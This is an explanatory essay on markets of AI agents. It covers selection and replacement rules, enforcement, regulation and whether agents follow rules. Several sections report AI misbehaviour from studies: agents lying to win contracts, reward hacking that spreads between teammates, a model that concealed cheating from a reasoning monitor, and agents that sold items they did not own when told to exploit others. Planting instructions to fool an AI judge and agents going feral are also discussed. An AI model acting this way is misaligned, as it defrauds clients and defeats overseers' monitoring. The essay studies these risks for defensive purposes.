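Removing the auctions lowered the score by less than one question in 20, while removing either kind of replacement lowered the average score to well below the single agent's. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the system replaces agents rather than from how they bid. A population that only copies its winners may keep repeating uncorrected mistakes.

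Selection in this market favoured specialists. When Qi and colleagues added an agent with access to all four research tools, it multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while agents with one tool each continued to spread.

Qi and colleagues also prove that, in any given situation, the highest bid that survives in the long run ends up within one small step of what the best available agent would earn there. They assume that the situation keeps recurring, that average earnings in it never change, and that whenever bids are too low, the next newcomer has some chance of being nearly as good as the best possible agent. Frequent model releases break the assumption of constant earnings, and a shared model can break the assumption about newcomers.

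The theorem is also about earnings, which may differ from usefulness. Payments among colluding agents cancel out. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a cartel can therefore survive, and even become a monopoly, as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders.

Good agents can also go broke through bad luck. Suppose an agent gains $1 on 60% of its jobs and loses $1 on the rest, and the operator removes it when its balance reaches zero. An agent that starts with $1 has a two-thirds chance of eventually going broke. With $5 the chance is 13%, and with $10 it is under 2%. An operator that gives newcomers very little starting money will therefore remove many agents that were worth keeping.

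### A market of silent calculators

Replacement can also destroy a quality that nobody meant to change. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

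One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another charged them 1 unit for each token they wrote and nothing for mistakes. When an agent went broke, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude rewrote that survivor's instructions "with variation" for a new agent. A third version, used as a comparison, had no money, and the program removed and copied agents at random.

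To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market, or write no more than 100 tokens in the second. The average agent met neither threshold at the start. No agent knew the rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned how to respond. The table shows averages over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
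|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for length | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes under random replacement could be due to chance, or Claude may tend to make instructions more thorough whenever it rewrites them. If so, selection caused only part of the rise to 94%. The fall to 10% went against any such tendency, so it is stronger evidence of selection.

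By the end, agents in the market that charged for length had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened under random replacement. A weakness in that founder's instructions could have spread to the whole market. Selection had not finished when the runs ended, since an average agent that wrote 160 tokens lost 60 units a round.

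Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one simple task, and their agents never traded with one another. A client who checked the sums would soon have stopped paying for wrong ones. The result matters more for work that clients can't easily check. If an operator charged code reviewers for the computing they used and paid them a flat fee per report, it might end up with reviewers that quickly report no faults in any code.

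### Why an unpriced quality can collapse

When two traits tend to vary together, selection on one also changes the other. Biologists call these correlated traits. In the arithmetic market, agents that wrote more were usually more accurate (a correlation of 0.82), because models calculate better when they write out their working.

An equation developed by the biologist Russell Lande predicts how two correlated traits change over one generation:

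change in length = variance of length × pressure on length + covariance × pressure on accuracy

change in accuracy = covariance × pressure on length + variance of accuracy × pressure on accuracy

Variance measures how much agents differ in one trait, and covariance measures how much two traits vary together. The pressure on a trait is how much an agent's relative success increases with one more unit of that trait while the other stays the same. If the market pays nothing for accuracy, the pressure on it is zero, but accuracy still changes because it varies with the other trait.

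Suppose the standard deviation, a typical difference from the average, is 100 tokens for length and 30 percentage points for accuracy. The variances are then 10,000 and 900, and a correlation of 0.82 gives a covariance of 0.82 × 100 × 30 = 2,460. If each extra token lowers an agent's relative success by 0.5%, the pressure on length is −0.005. In the next generation, average length falls by 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 tokens and average accuracy falls by 2,460 × 0.005 = 12.3 percentage points, even though there was no direct selection against accuracy.

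The operator can hold accuracy steady by rewarding it with a pressure of 12.3 ÷ 900, or about 0.014 per percentage point. But that reward also favours longer answers, so answers shrink by only about 16 tokens instead of 50. With accuracy and length this strongly correlated, keeping accuracy constant gives up two-thirds of the reduction in length.

The equation is only a rough guide for AI agents. It assumes that the variances and covariance stay constant, and it counts only inherited differences, whereas the 0.82 comes from the agents' overall behaviour. It does suggest that operators should monitor the qualities that clients value but the market doesn't pay for. Some links between traits will be hard to predict. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated ways.

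### Faster elimination

Removing weak agents faster made the market worse in Diagon, a simulation in which 25 agents hire one another. The standard rule removes the poorest agent every six rounds, whether or not it is insolvent, and adds a copy of the richest. Liu and colleagues also tried removing three agents every three rounds, the only change they tested that made every measure worse. They describe this as triple the pressure, but it removes six times as many agents per round.

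They ran this version only once and did not test why it failed. It may have failed because buyers knew less about whom they were hiring. Over 24 rounds, the faster rule makes about as many replacements as there are agents, and each newcomer starts without a record.

Another possible reason is that early rankings depend more on luck. Suppose one agent earns $1 a round more than another on average, but the difference varies from round to round with a standard deviation of $4. The better agent has about a 33% chance of being poorer after 3 rounds, compared with 27% after 6 rounds and 11% after 24. An operator that removes the poorer agent after 3 rounds will therefore often remove the better one.

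Even slow elimination may eventually lead to more disputes. When Liu and colleagues extended the market to 48 rounds, disputes increased in the second half. They attribute this increase to selection making the agents more alike.

### Competition and deception

If clients can't check what sellers tell them, selection can favour sellers that lie. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 imaginary contracts. Two agents competed for each contract by describing what they could do. GPT-4o played the client and chose between them without knowing their true abilities. A second copy of GPT-4o, which knew their abilities, counted the false claims.

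After one session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its messages that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%, although nobody had told it to deceive. All six models became more successful and more deceptive. But they had lied in at least 84% of sessions from the beginning, so competition increased deception that was already common. The study doesn't separate the effect of the extra lies from that of better salesmanship. No agent went broke or was copied, so the changes came from individual agents learning rather than from selection within a population.

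Ying and colleagues conclude that deception carries over to new contracts more easily than honesty. On nine new contracts, Qwen won all of its contests after guidance towards deception and 67% after guidance towards honesty. However, the guidance towards honesty didn't reliably make agents more honest. With it, Gemini and Kimi told falsehoods in fewer of their messages but made more false claims per session, over 5 compared with fewer than 4 for agents without such guidance. The study may therefore be comparing two ways of misleading a client rather than deception with honesty.

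El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a method closer to selection. Two small models wrote pairs of sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Audiences of 20 simulated people chose the version they preferred, and training reinforced that version. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. A reported 14% rise in deceptive marketing was from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about one more misleading pitch in 300. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but it fell in the other model's posts. One model's sales pitches became more misleading while selling hardly any better, so some of the deception may be a side effect of the training and bring no competitive advantage.

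Lande's equation suggests a remedy for both cases, which is to select for honesty directly. The market operator can do this by checking a sample of claims and fining agents for false ones. The rule for sizing deposits also applies to these fines.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will tend to make the most influential AI agents selfish. Here "selfish" means that an agent behaves in ways that spread its own information, such as its code or instructions, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

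Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI agents could easily meet all three. Hendrycks then compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy it. A careful developer cannot prevent this just by making its own agents safe, because less scrupulous agents will outcompete them. Change could also be very fast, since a new generation of agents might take minutes.

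Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dogs, many of which people have bred to be meek and obedient. The three conditions don't specify who does the selecting. In nature nobody does, and selfishness is usually an advantage, but under domestication people control reproduction and can choose the traits they like. So far, people also decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they would probably remove a system that showed signs of deceit. An AI might hide its selfishness to avoid removal, but it would have to be selfish already, so selection would not explain how it became selfish.

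Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and might build AI weapons. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources, could be a grave danger. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures and finds it strange that people neglect it. He thinks the better-known argument, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself, rests on contested assumptions. The debate resumed in 2026 when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a warning about AI that can evolve. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry treats their paper as important but disagrees about how close the threat is.

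The arithmetic market lies between the two positions. Pilgrim and colleagues wrote the rules for every replacement, so their agents were domesticated, yet the population that paid for length became almost useless. Under Hendrycks's definition, those agents were selfish, because they spread by taking payment for wrong answers. But nothing in the experiment suggests they would seek power or resist being shut down.

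Control over reproduction therefore protects people only from traits that somebody looks for. Unlike a dog breeder, who notices if a puppy bites, a market operator that automatically copies its richest agent sees only the agent's balance. The operator could keep much of a breeder's control by having someone examine a sample of each agent's work before copying the agent, and by refusing to copy agents that made their money in ways clients would object to.

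### What a successor should inherit

Simulations differ in what a replacement agent inherits. In Economy of Minds and the arithmetic market, a successor gets altered instructions and a fresh sum of money. In Diagon, it gets the richest agent's model and skills and the eliminated agent's remaining balance, but no reputation. Liu and colleagues withheld reputation so that newcomers would have to earn trust. No experiment has compared these rules within a single market, so the choice between them rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

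Operators copy an agent for its skills, but every successor may also inherit the same weaknesses, as could have happened in the arithmetic market. An operator could reduce this risk by limiting the number of descendants from one parent or reserving some places for agents with a different origin.

Debts should stay with the owner who incurred them. An owner who could abandon them and start again would have the same reason to make bad bets as one who expects a rescue. But if a different firm enters with a copy of a successful agent, charging that firm for another owner's debts would only discourage it from entering. Diagon's rule could do this, since a successor to an agent with a negative balance would start in debt.

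The hardest question is how much of an agent's reputation its copies and successors should inherit. If copies inherit a good record in full, an owner can use one agent's record to vouch for many copies, including those whose instructions it has changed for the worse. If they inherit nothing, an honest firm has to prove itself again after every update, and a dishonest firm can escape a bad record by calling its next agent a successor.

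The operator can use AI-Work's reputation formula to reach a compromise, by starting a copy at its parent's record instead of the market average and giving that starting value the weight of a single job. The copy of a reviewer with a record of 0.9 would start at 0.9, but one job of quality 0.2 would bring it down to 0.55. If the copy had started from a market average of 0.6, the same job would have brought it down to 0.4. The parent's record helps the copy win its first jobs but doesn't protect it for long. The operator would also have to lower the parent's score when a copy did badly, or the owner could risk one copy after another without harming the original's score.

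The penalty for a bad record should depend on how the agent earned it. A reviewer that went broke because rivals were cheaper has done nothing wrong, and its owner should be able to try again without a penalty. A record of cheating should apply to every later agent from the same owner.

| | Repaired agent from the same owner | Copy of a successful agent, run by a different firm |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Keeps them, with the fault corrected | Receives them if the original's owner agrees |
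| Debts | The owner still owes them | None |
| Good reputation | Starting value only | Starting value only, if the operator can confirm what was copied |
| Record of cheating | Follows the owner | Only the new firm's own record counts |
| Clients' private files | Only with each client's consent | None |

The operator can apply these rules only if it knows who owns each agent. Otherwise, changing an agent's name would erase the debts and the record of cheating.

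## Who enforces the rules, and whether agents obey them

A market operator that knows who owns an agent still has to notice when the agent breaks a rule, and then do something about it. Suppose a code reviewer charges $40 for a job that includes a security test. It reports that the code passed, but it never ran the test. Enforcing the contract takes six steps:

| Step | In this case | How much software can do |
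|---|---|---|
| Record | The operator logs every program the reviewer runs | All of it, for anything that happens on the operator's system |
| Detect | A script finds no test in the log | All of it, if the log covers what the rule is about |
| Attribute | The registry names the owner, who blames another agent that the reviewer hired | It can trace the accounts but may not settle who was at fault |
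| Decide | Someone works out whether the contract required the test | Most of it for exact terms, much less for a word like "thorough" |
| Penalise | The operator refunds the client and takes the deposit | All of it, up to the amount the operator holds |
| Appeal | The owner shows that the test ran on another machine | It can collect the evidence, but a person should decide |

Recording a problem doesn't help if nobody uses the record. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which AI agents bought and sold goods for their users. In some runs, the platform saved a warning when an inspected item failed a check against the seller's inventory, but didn't show it to the buyer, and 843 of the 881 deals with such a warning went through. The buyers' own inspections were little help, because when a seller didn't have the item, the inspection tool generated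 a quality rating that matched the seller's description. Buyers did respond when an inspection showed them a problem. In runs where some agents were instructed to cheat, buyers cancelled 31 of the 38 deals in which an inspection contradicted the listing.

Appeals matter because, when cheating is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest jobs than dishonest ones. Suppose reviewers cheat on 1% of 10,000 jobs, and a detector catches 95% of the cheats but also flags 2% of the honest jobs. It then flags 95 cheats and 198 honest jobs. An operator could freeze a flagged agent's deposit immediately but give the owner a week to respond before taking it.

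### When the judge is an AI

Scripts can check whether a seller owns an item, but not whether a message gives away personal information. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge questions like the second. Using it on 48 simulations would have cost about $6,500 at list prices, so it makes sense to use scripts wherever they can do the check.

An AI judge may share the faults of the agents it judges. If three judges each miss 10% of cheats, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses 2.8%. If they all run on one model and miss the same cheats, the majority still misses 10%, however many judges are added.

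A model can sometimes catch cheating by copies of itself, though. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), an OpenAI model reviewed code written by other copies of itself and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But these cheats were visible in the code, for example as lines that returned the answer a particular test expected. A code reviewer that falsely claims to have read a file carefully leaves no such evidence.

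Agents can also deceive a judge. A reviewer could plant an instruction to approve its work in the text the judge reads, or bury the one relevant fact in thousands of pages of logs. Penalties may teach agents to hide their cheating better. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and training penalised any cheating the monitor found. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions.

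Removing agents that the judge catches could have a similar effect on a whole market. Suppose 90 agents cheat in an obvious way that the judge catches 90% of the time, and ten cheat in a subtle way that it catches 10% of the time. After one round of removals, nine of each kind remain. After two, about one obvious cheat and eight subtle ones remain. The judge would catch 82% of cheats in the first round but only 18% in the third. An operator that counts only convictions might think it had almost eliminated cheating. It could avoid this mistake by planting known cheats among the real cases and having people check some of the work the judge approved.

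### Who answers for an agent's contract

An AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out, so anyone enforcing the law has to look for a person or company behind it.

In the United States, an agent can commit its principal to a contract. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the principal. Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) notes that courts have room to decide when attribution is appropriate. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also covers deals between two agents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the act. According to the legal presentation *Delegating to Machines*, such deals can be valid even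 if no person knew about them or read the terms.

The harder cases involve agents that exceed their instructions. Suppose a client tells its agent to spend up to $50 on a review, and the agent agrees to pay $400. The agent had no actual authority to do that, but the client may still have to pay if the client's own words or conduct led the reviewer's owner to reasonably believe it did. A market that displays each agent's verified spending limit would prevent most such disputes, because nobody could reasonably believe that an agent with a displayed limit of $50 may spend $400.

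It is harder to judge whether an agent has obeyed vague instructions. In Project Deal, Anthropic's market in employees' belongings, an agent bought its owner a duplicate of a snowboard the owner already had. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks whether that agent exceeded its mandate, which came from a brief interview. The agent may only have made an unwise purchase within its authority. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Agentic commerce*, accepts that people who trade through a fixed algorithm can intend the resulting contracts without knowing the terms, but questions whether the same is true of people who trade through an AI that sets terms using its own judgement.

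Under a California law enacted in 2025, a company that developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend itself in a lawsuit over harm by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or who else was at fault, so a reviewer's owner might blame the developer of the underlying model. PYMNTS reports that the European Union's AI Act also assigns responsibility to particular companies in the supply chain, however autonomous the system is.

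WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the August 2026 decision in Amazon's case against Perplexity as the first federal appeals ruling on how the computer-hacking law applies to AI agents. But the ruling was about access to a website, and the case continues, so it does not settle who pays when an agent breaks a contract.

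### Three possible enforcers

| | Information | Powers | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market operator | Sees every bid, message and payment in its own market, but little outside it | Can withhold payment, take deposits and close accounts within seconds | Earns fees from the agents it polices, and may own some of them |
| State | Can demand records, but has to know what to ask for | Can fine owners, seize assets and prosecute people, usually only within its borders | May give in to lobbying or protect a national industry |
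| Licensed private regulator | Can require access to its clients' systems and compare many clients | Can set technical requirements and collect fines, under its contract and government authorisation | Depends on fees from the companies it regulates |

The state's main weakness is a lack of information. Much of what a regulator would need to know about a leading model stays inside the company that built it. Hadfield contrasts AI with cars, which a regulator can buy and crash-test. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned about hacking failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 only because the companies disclosed them. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification as the solution.

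*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes in more detail how a regulatory market could operate. For code review, the government's target might be a maximum rate of data leaks from reviewed code. Every reviewer's owner would have to hire a licensed regulator but could switch to another. One regulator might examine a sample of finished reviews, while another might connect to the reviewers' systems and block risky actions. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but all would have to meet the target.

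The government would then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. A regulator could also hold licences from several countries, so an owner might satisfy all those countries through one regulator even if they disagreed about the targets.

Any certifier that applicants pay may be too lenient. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that current proposals of this kind would typically let developers choose their certifiers as well as pay them. It proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers' own money is at risk.

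Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep regulators strict. Suppose a regulator could gain $500,000 a year by going easy on its clients, and its licence is worth $5 million. Leniency pays unless the government has at least a 10% chance each year of catching it and revoking the licence. The threat is hard to believe if one regulator oversees most of the market, because revoking its licence would leave most agents without a regulator. Hadfield and Clark suggest capping each regulator's market share, but acknowledge that a small industry may not support enough regulators. They also cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the safety approval of Boeing's 737 MAX as failures of government oversight.

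Private regulators would need staff who understand AI, and would hire many of them from the companies they regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell their investments in the industry, keeping recent industry employees off regulators' boards, and limiting the share of staff with industry experience.

US lawmakers have applied the idea to AI developers, not to agents in a market. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to submit to review by licensed private verifiers. In November, one of its two sponsors was rewriting the bill and the other had not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). LawAI reports that Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers,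 whose certificates would help a company in court.

### Do agents follow the rules?

Markets would need little enforcement if agents obeyed the rules. To test whether they do, Wang and colleagues ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days. They then made copies of each market, put one of five models in charge of the same 20 agents, and ran each copy for another week. The agents had instructions to list only items they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private. In some copies, the 20 tested agents also had to complete a set number of deals within a few days. In others, they also had instructions to take money from other traders, for example by selling items they did not own.

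The table gives the share of the tested sellers' agreed deals that both sides confirmed as complete although the item was unavailable or its condition was worse than advertised:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
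| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Under ordinary instructions, every model tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Adding deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107. But the agents also agreed to more deals (1,921 instead of 1,457), which may explain much of the increase. Attempts per 100 deals rose only from about 4.9 to 5.6.

When its principal told it to exploit others, GPT-5.4 obeyed and broke the market's rules. An agent that always obeys will cheat for a dishonest principal. The same instructions hardly changed GPT-5.5's behavior, so it could be useful for a market operator to test agents with such instructions before admitting them.

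Cheating also raised average earnings, from $20 a week under ordinary instructions to $33 under instructions to exploit others, mostly through sales of items the sellers never had. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings as if every inspection revealed the truth and buyers refused bad items. On that basis, cheating added only 53 cents a week, with earnings of $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit others. The recalculation used completed runs, and agents facing real inspections might have found other ways to cheat. Wang and colleagues also ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once.

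#### Learning to cheat from others

Agents that follow a rule when alone may break it when they see others do so. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In the basic task, an agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass was therefore cheating, or "reward hacking".

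Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6-luna, but an accepted cheat also increased cheating in the other OpenAI models and two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

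Punishing the cheat afterwards helped only partly. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record went on to cheat. Early warnings worked better. In teams with one cheat that nobody had yet marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 cheated after two warnings. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

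These agents were teammates, with no money at stake and no honest way to pass the test. Competing code reviewers usually can't see one another's work, and they have deposits to lose, so copying should be less common among them unless the operator publishes successful reviews as examples. Another result probably applies more directly to competing agents. When agents working alone learned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such information. Agents in every market learn what it pays for, which may tempt them to cheat even if they have never seen another agent do it.

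An owner may be able to break an agent's habit of cheating by starting a new session. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. Fresh agents that took over with only the old agents' notes cheated 39% of the time.

### Rules that do not depend on good intentions

Both studies relied mainly on instructions, which work only if the agent is inclined to follow them. An operator can often replace an instruction with a rule the agent cannot break.

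| Aim | Works only if the agent cooperates | Works even if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sell each item once | Tell sellers not to promise it twice | Reserve the item when the seller accepts an offer |
| Get code that really works | Tell programmers not to write code for particular tests | Run hidden tests before accepting the code |
| Keep a client's code private | Tell the reviewer not to copy it | Run the reviewer on a machine with no outside connection |
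| Stay within a budget | Tell the agent its limit | Have the bank refuse larger payments |

BazaarBench left sellers to reserve items themselves, as some real second-hand markets do. Automatic reservation would have stopped sellers from accepting two offers for one unit, regardless of their instructions.

Such rules work only as well as the checks that enforce them. During the first 30 days, BazaarBench blocked listings whose titles did not match the seller's inventory. Yet 292 of 318 attempts to list an item the seller did not own reached the market.

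Agents' good intentions still matter where no check exists. An operator cannot force a reviewer to think hard about difficult code, or to warn others about a cheat that only the reviewer has noticed. The warnings that worked well in Vaid's experiments came from honest agents.

### Who controls the rules?

Even a rule that no agent can break is useless if agents or their owners can get it changed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary incentives could lead people to gradually lose influence over the main systems of society, including the economy, without a sudden leap in AI or an openly hostile system.

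In a market, this could start with owners spending money to weaken rules. Suppose an inspection rule costs one large owner of code-review agents $1 million a year and saves 200,000 clients $10 each. The clients gain $2 million in total, but none will spend much to protect $10, while the owner would pay up to $1 million a year to remove the rule. If it succeeds, it has more money to spend on weakening the next one. If the owner also lets its agents decide how to lobby, or if agents can legally own property, people may gradually stop directing the process. Agents could also gain influence without paying for it if operators and governments came to depend on AI to draft rules and decide cases.

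One reply is that agents cannot own anything today, so this is the familiar problem of companies shaping their own regulation. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Jack Clark, who helped design regulatory markets, co-founded Anthropic. Neither fact makes the proposals bad, but large developers can afford audits more easily than small rivals. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to invest in political influence, but the AIs' owners could still do so.

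People may also resist before they lose much power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people are losing influence. Voters could interrupt it. Lau and colleagues report that in an exit poll at the November 2026 US elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The poll shows that voters care about the issue, but they may still not get effective rules. Their influence could also weaken if governments came to depend less on people's work and taxes.

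A market operator can make it harder to buy changes to its rules. It could have people with no stake in any agent approve changes, and pay them from a fixed charge on every job so that no large seller could threaten their funding. It could also publish each proposed change a month in advance, with an estimate of who would gain and who would lose. The clients in the example would then at least know about a proposal that would take $10 a year from each of them.
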